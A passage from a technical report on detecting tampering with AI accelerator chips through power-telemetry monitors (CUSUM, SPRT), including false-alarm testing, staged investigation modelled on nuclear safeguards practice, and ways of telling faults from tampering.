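However, a good monitor will often fail this trial. A monitor with exactly the permitted rate would average three false alarms in 11 days and would have none only 5% of the time. Even one with half the permitted rate would fail 78% of the time. A longer trial can allow some alarms. Ten alarms in 62 days give the same upper limit on the false alarm rate as none in 11 days, and a monitor with half the permitted rate would pass the longer trial about three times in four.

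The trial also shouldn't begin as soon as the verifier switches on the monitor. Every sum starts at zero, and a false alarm typically takes about four days to build up, so there will be hardly any false alarms in the first few days. Running the monitor for at least a week before the trial keeps this quiet period out of the results.

### When chips raise alarms together

Readings from chips in the same fleet are correlated. A firmware update can change every chip's readings in one day. Chips on the same cooling loop warm up together. A large training job takes thousands of chips through the same phases at once, so an error in the power model for one phase moves all their residuals in the same direction.

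Suppose a cooling fault occurs once in five years and sets off alarms on 500 chips. That adds an average of 100 false alarms a year and doubles the fleet's total. An 11-day trial has less than a 1% chance of including such a fault. Testing more chips on the same cooling system doesn't help, because evidence about shared faults grows with calendar time and not with chip-hours. Showing with 95% confidence that these faults happen less than once in five years would take 15 years without one.

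No trial can last that long, so the verifier has to handle shared changes in other ways. It can require notice of firmware updates and treat alarms that start together as one event. It can also subtract each hall's average residual from the residuals of its chips. This removes shared changes but also hides tampering that affects every chip in the hall equally, so the verifier has to run a separate CUSUM on the hall average.

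Block resampling gives a more realistic estimate of how uncertain a measured alarm rate is. The verifier cuts the record into blocks, draws blocks at random with replacement until it has a new record of the same length, and counts the alarms. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the count could vary. Kimpson resampled ten-minute blocks of the monitor's output because overlapping windows made successive alarms dependent and the 3/E bound only approximate. For the fleet, a block should cover at least a week because a false alarm takes days to build up. It should also include every chip, so that alarms with a shared cause stay together.

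Suppose a fleet has 50 false alarms in 26 weeks, 30 of them in a week when the cooling failed. If the alarms were independent, the 95% interval for the half-year count would be 37 to 66. Resampling whole weeks gives roughly 15 to 110, because a resampled record may include the week of the cooling failure three times or not at all. Resampling can't account for a kind of event that never occurred during the recording.

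### Measuring the delay

To measure how well the monitor detects changes, the verifier needs changes of known size and starting time. The easiest method is to add 5 watts to recorded telemetry from a randomly chosen chip, starting at a random hour, and run the monitor on the result. The verifier can repeat this thousands of times. These seeded changes test the monitor against real outliers and autocorrelation, but they don't test the probe, so the verifier also needs the physical test loads described earlier as positive controls, which test both.

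The results should include the whole distribution of delays, because an average can be misleading. Suppose the recording ends 30 days after each seeded change of only 2.5 watts. About 29% of the changes will still be undetected. The average delay for the others will be 15 days, but the average for all the changes would be 25 days if the recording continued until every one was detected. It is better to report the median delay, the time by which 95% of changes are detected, and the share still undetected when the recording ends.

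If a change begins while an alarm is already on, the detection delay would appear to be zero, so these cases need separate treatment. Kimpson left them out of the delay figures and counted them as detections only if the monitor had flagged at most a fifth of the nearby windows that contained no training.

### Investigating an alarm in stages

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed guidance on what a plant should do after an alarm. In an example from the NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria* (1995), staff first check the data and calculations for mistakes. They then trace the figures back to the original records, look for an offsetting gain elsewhere in the plant, and narrow down the time and place of the apparent loss. They report the apparent loss to security, stop processing and remeasure the material only after these steps. The NRC normally expects the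 check for mistakes within 24 hours and the whole investigation within about three days, while memories are fresh and the material is still available.

A chip verifier can follow the same principle, with easy checks first and intrusive ones last. It should preserve the evidence before starting. A nuclear plant suspends processing after a large alarm to preserve the material that staff need to remeasure. An accelerator can usually keep working, but the operator should not repair it, move it or update its firmware until the verifier has copied the logs and finished the relevant tests.

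The verifier checks the sensor by looking for calculation errors, missing readings and recent updates, and by comparing the probe with the chip's own power report and with a reference probe. The eCFR sets two limits for similar checks, which a sound instrument would exceed 5% and 0.1% of the time. Plants must investigate any result that exceeds the 5% limit. If a result exceeds the 0.1% limit, they must stop using the instrument for accounting until it is back within the 5% limit.

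The verifier can confirm an alarm by running a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) on fresh data. With hourly readings and the limits chosen earlier, this test takes an average of 37 hours to clear an untouched chip and 54 hours to flag one with a 0.5σ shift. A 5-watt alteration would trigger both the original alarm and this test about six days after it began, on average. If the one-week deadline applies to the confirmed alarm, that leaves only about a day of margin, and the verifier needs a faster design.

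Inspectors rerun a known workload from the witnessed baseline recording. If the extra power disappears, the likely cause is the operator's work or the model that predicts its power, and the verifier should consider undeclared work. If the extra power remains, leaving the chip idle helps identify the cause. An added device that always draws 5 watts is easier to detect at idle, where σ was 2 watts in the earlier example, and about three readings are enough to detect it. Extra power from a hot, leaky chip should shrink as the chip cools. An operator might switch off an added device during the test, but the extra power would then return after the inspectors left, and few faults would follow that pattern.

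Inspectors **swap the suspect chip**, or its whole server, with one that has behaved normally. If the shift moves with the chip, the cause is in the chip. If it stays at the original position, the cause is in the probe, the power supply, the cooling or something else attached there. The shift may also vanish, for example because the move fixed a loose connection. Inspectors should compare changes from normal levels rather than raw power, because those levels differ between chips and between positions. They should also photograph seals and cables before the swap, which may destroy evidence.

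**Inspect physically.** The last stage is to open the enclosure and examine the chip, the board and the wiring. If inspectors find one altered chip, they should look for others. The NRC gives a formula for the size of a random sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of items, d is the smallest number of altered items that would matter, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For 10,000 chips, with d = 100 and β = 1%, the sample is about 450. If a sample at a nuclear plant turns up a defective item, staff take a further sample twice as large from the same group, and another defect leads to a complete inventory. For the fleet, the second sample would be about 900 chips.

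### What the second test removes

The SPRT removes almost all chance alarms, because a chance alarm comes from an unlucky run of readings that fresh readings are unlikely to repeat. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the fleet's 100 chance alarms a year fall to 0.1, or one every ten years. The NRC has a similar goal for large chance alarms that a plant cannot resolve. Its guidance gives the limit as one in ten years in one passage and one in five years in another.

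The true figure for chips will be somewhat worse, because an alarm is more likely to come from a chip whose baseline is too low, and the SPRT uses the same baseline.

A lasting benign fault really does change the chip's power, so the fresh readings show the same shift. The SPRT flags a lasting 5-watt increase 99% of the time, whether a fault or tampering caused it. At the GPU fault rates given earlier, faults could easily cause more alarms than chance does. The table shows a hypothetical case with one altered chip and 1,000 lasting faults a year that error codes don't explain, each adding 5 watts.

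| Cause | CUSUM alarms a year | Still suspect after the SPRT |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 100 | 0.1 |
| Benign fault | 1,000 | 990 |
| Tampering | 1 | 0.99 |

One suspect in 1,101 is an altered chip before the SPRT, and about one in 1,000 is afterwards. Stricter limits would not help, since they would only reduce the 0.1 further. The later stages, which look for the cause of the shift, are needed to separate the altered chip from the other 990.

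The SPRT clears faults that have gone away by the time it runs, but it also clears tampering that has stopped. If the agreement allows it, the verifier should therefore wait until the SPRT has finished before telling the operator about an alarm. It should also keep a record of every alarm the SPRT clears. An untouched chip has about a 1% probability of raising another alarm by chance within a year, so a second alarm on the same chip is a good reason to continue to the later stages, even if the SPRT clears that one too.

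### Telling a fault from tampering

The best evidence for a fault is a repair that works. If replacing a worn fan brings the power back to normal, the fan was probably the cause. Other signs of a fault are error codes, replaced memory rows, a matching rise in temperature, and the same problem in other chips of the same age and model.

Evidence for tampering includes a broken seal, a signal from an enclosure sensor, and a shift that began around the time someone had access to the chip. The CUSUM's estimate of when the shift began can be wrong by days, so a match with the access log is only weak evidence by itself. If the probe and the chip's report disagree, that suggests a false reading or a broken sensor. A shift that disappears whenever inspectors are present is harder to explain by an innocent cause.

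None of these signs is conclusive, and an operator could damage a fan to provide an excuse. Inspectors therefore need rules for what evidence is enough to accept an innocent cause. The NRC accepts a correctable mistake as the cause if there is direct evidence for it, or at least two independent pieces of indirect evidence. Chip inspectors could similarly accept a fault as the cause if repairing it removes the shift, or if two separate sources, such as the error log and a thermal image, support the same fault.

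Under the eCFR, a plant may also close an alarm without finding the cause if it can show that no material is missing. It can check this by weighing the material again. A chip verifier rarely has an equivalent option because no single measurement shows that nobody has altered a chip.

Some alarms will remain unexplained. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a verification system for rival states. It warns that the threat of detection weakens if an operator can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false positives, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. It also proposes an agreed budget for some faults, beyond which the verifier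 becomes suspicious.

A verifier could apply such a budget to unexplained alarms. If an honest fleet averages 20 independent unexplained alarms a year, it will have more than 30 in only about one year in 75. A limit of 30 would still let an operator hide about ten altered chips in an average year, provided inspectors could not recognise the alterations. The eCFR requires nuclear plants to look for trends in their test results as well as judge each result. A chip verifier could look for trends by running another CUSUM on the monthly number of unexplained alarms.

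The IAEA treats an anomaly as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that restricts the agency's ability to reach a conclusion about a state. Inspectors first follow up an inconsistency in the records, which may have an innocent cause. If nobody can explain it, the agency may eventually determine that material is missing. The glossary's examples of possible anomalies include tampering with the agency's equipment, refusing access, and questions that remain open after follow-up. A chip agreement could also count a refusal to allow the known workload or the swap as an anomaly, so that an operator couldn't end an investigation by blocking it.

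Alarm investigations need testing too. *Monitoring Alarm Resolution Effectiveness* (1984) argues that nuclear plants should check whether staff apply their procedures consistently and whether the causes they record are the real ones. A chip verifier could leave a hidden 5-watt test load in place after it triggers an alarm and see whether the inspectors find it or attribute the extra power to ageing.

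### When to reset the CUSUM

The verifier should not reset the CUSUM just because an alarm has occurred. While the investigation continues, the sum can keep running under the kind of cap described earlier. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the SPRT clears the chip, the verifier resets the sum to zero and keeps the old baseline.
- If a repair removes the shift, the verifier restarts the sum at h/2, about 11.7, in case the repair has failed.
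- If the cause is harmless but permanent, such as ageing, inspectors witness a new baseline recording and keep the original for comparison. The sum then restarts at zero.
- If nobody can explain the shift, the alarm stays on and the baseline stays unchanged.

Mistakenly resetting the CUSUM to zero while keeping the old baseline does limited harm, because it takes only about another 90 hours to detect a 5-watt alteration again. Mistakenly accepting a new baseline is much worse, because it permanently hides the alteration.

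### How failures show themselves

| Failure | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| The readings are more autocorrelated than the verifier assumed | Too many false alarms, spread across many chips and dates |
| One chip's baseline is too low | Repeated alarms from that chip, often with an estimated start soon after the last reset |
| Firmware, cooling or workload changes for many chips | A cluster of alarms with similar estimated starting times |
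| The threshold is too high across the fleet | Missed test loads and too few alarms (a month without any has about a 1 in 4,000 chance) |
| A probe is stuck | Residuals with almost no scatter, and a missed test load |
| The baseline absorbs a slow change | A baseline that moves steadily towards its cap, and a known workload that no longer matches the first recording |
| The operator keeps the sum just below the threshold | A sum that stays high for weeks, and an alarm almost as soon as a test load starts |
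| Inspectors accept weak explanations | Hidden test loads recorded as faults, and many "faults" that no repair has fixed |
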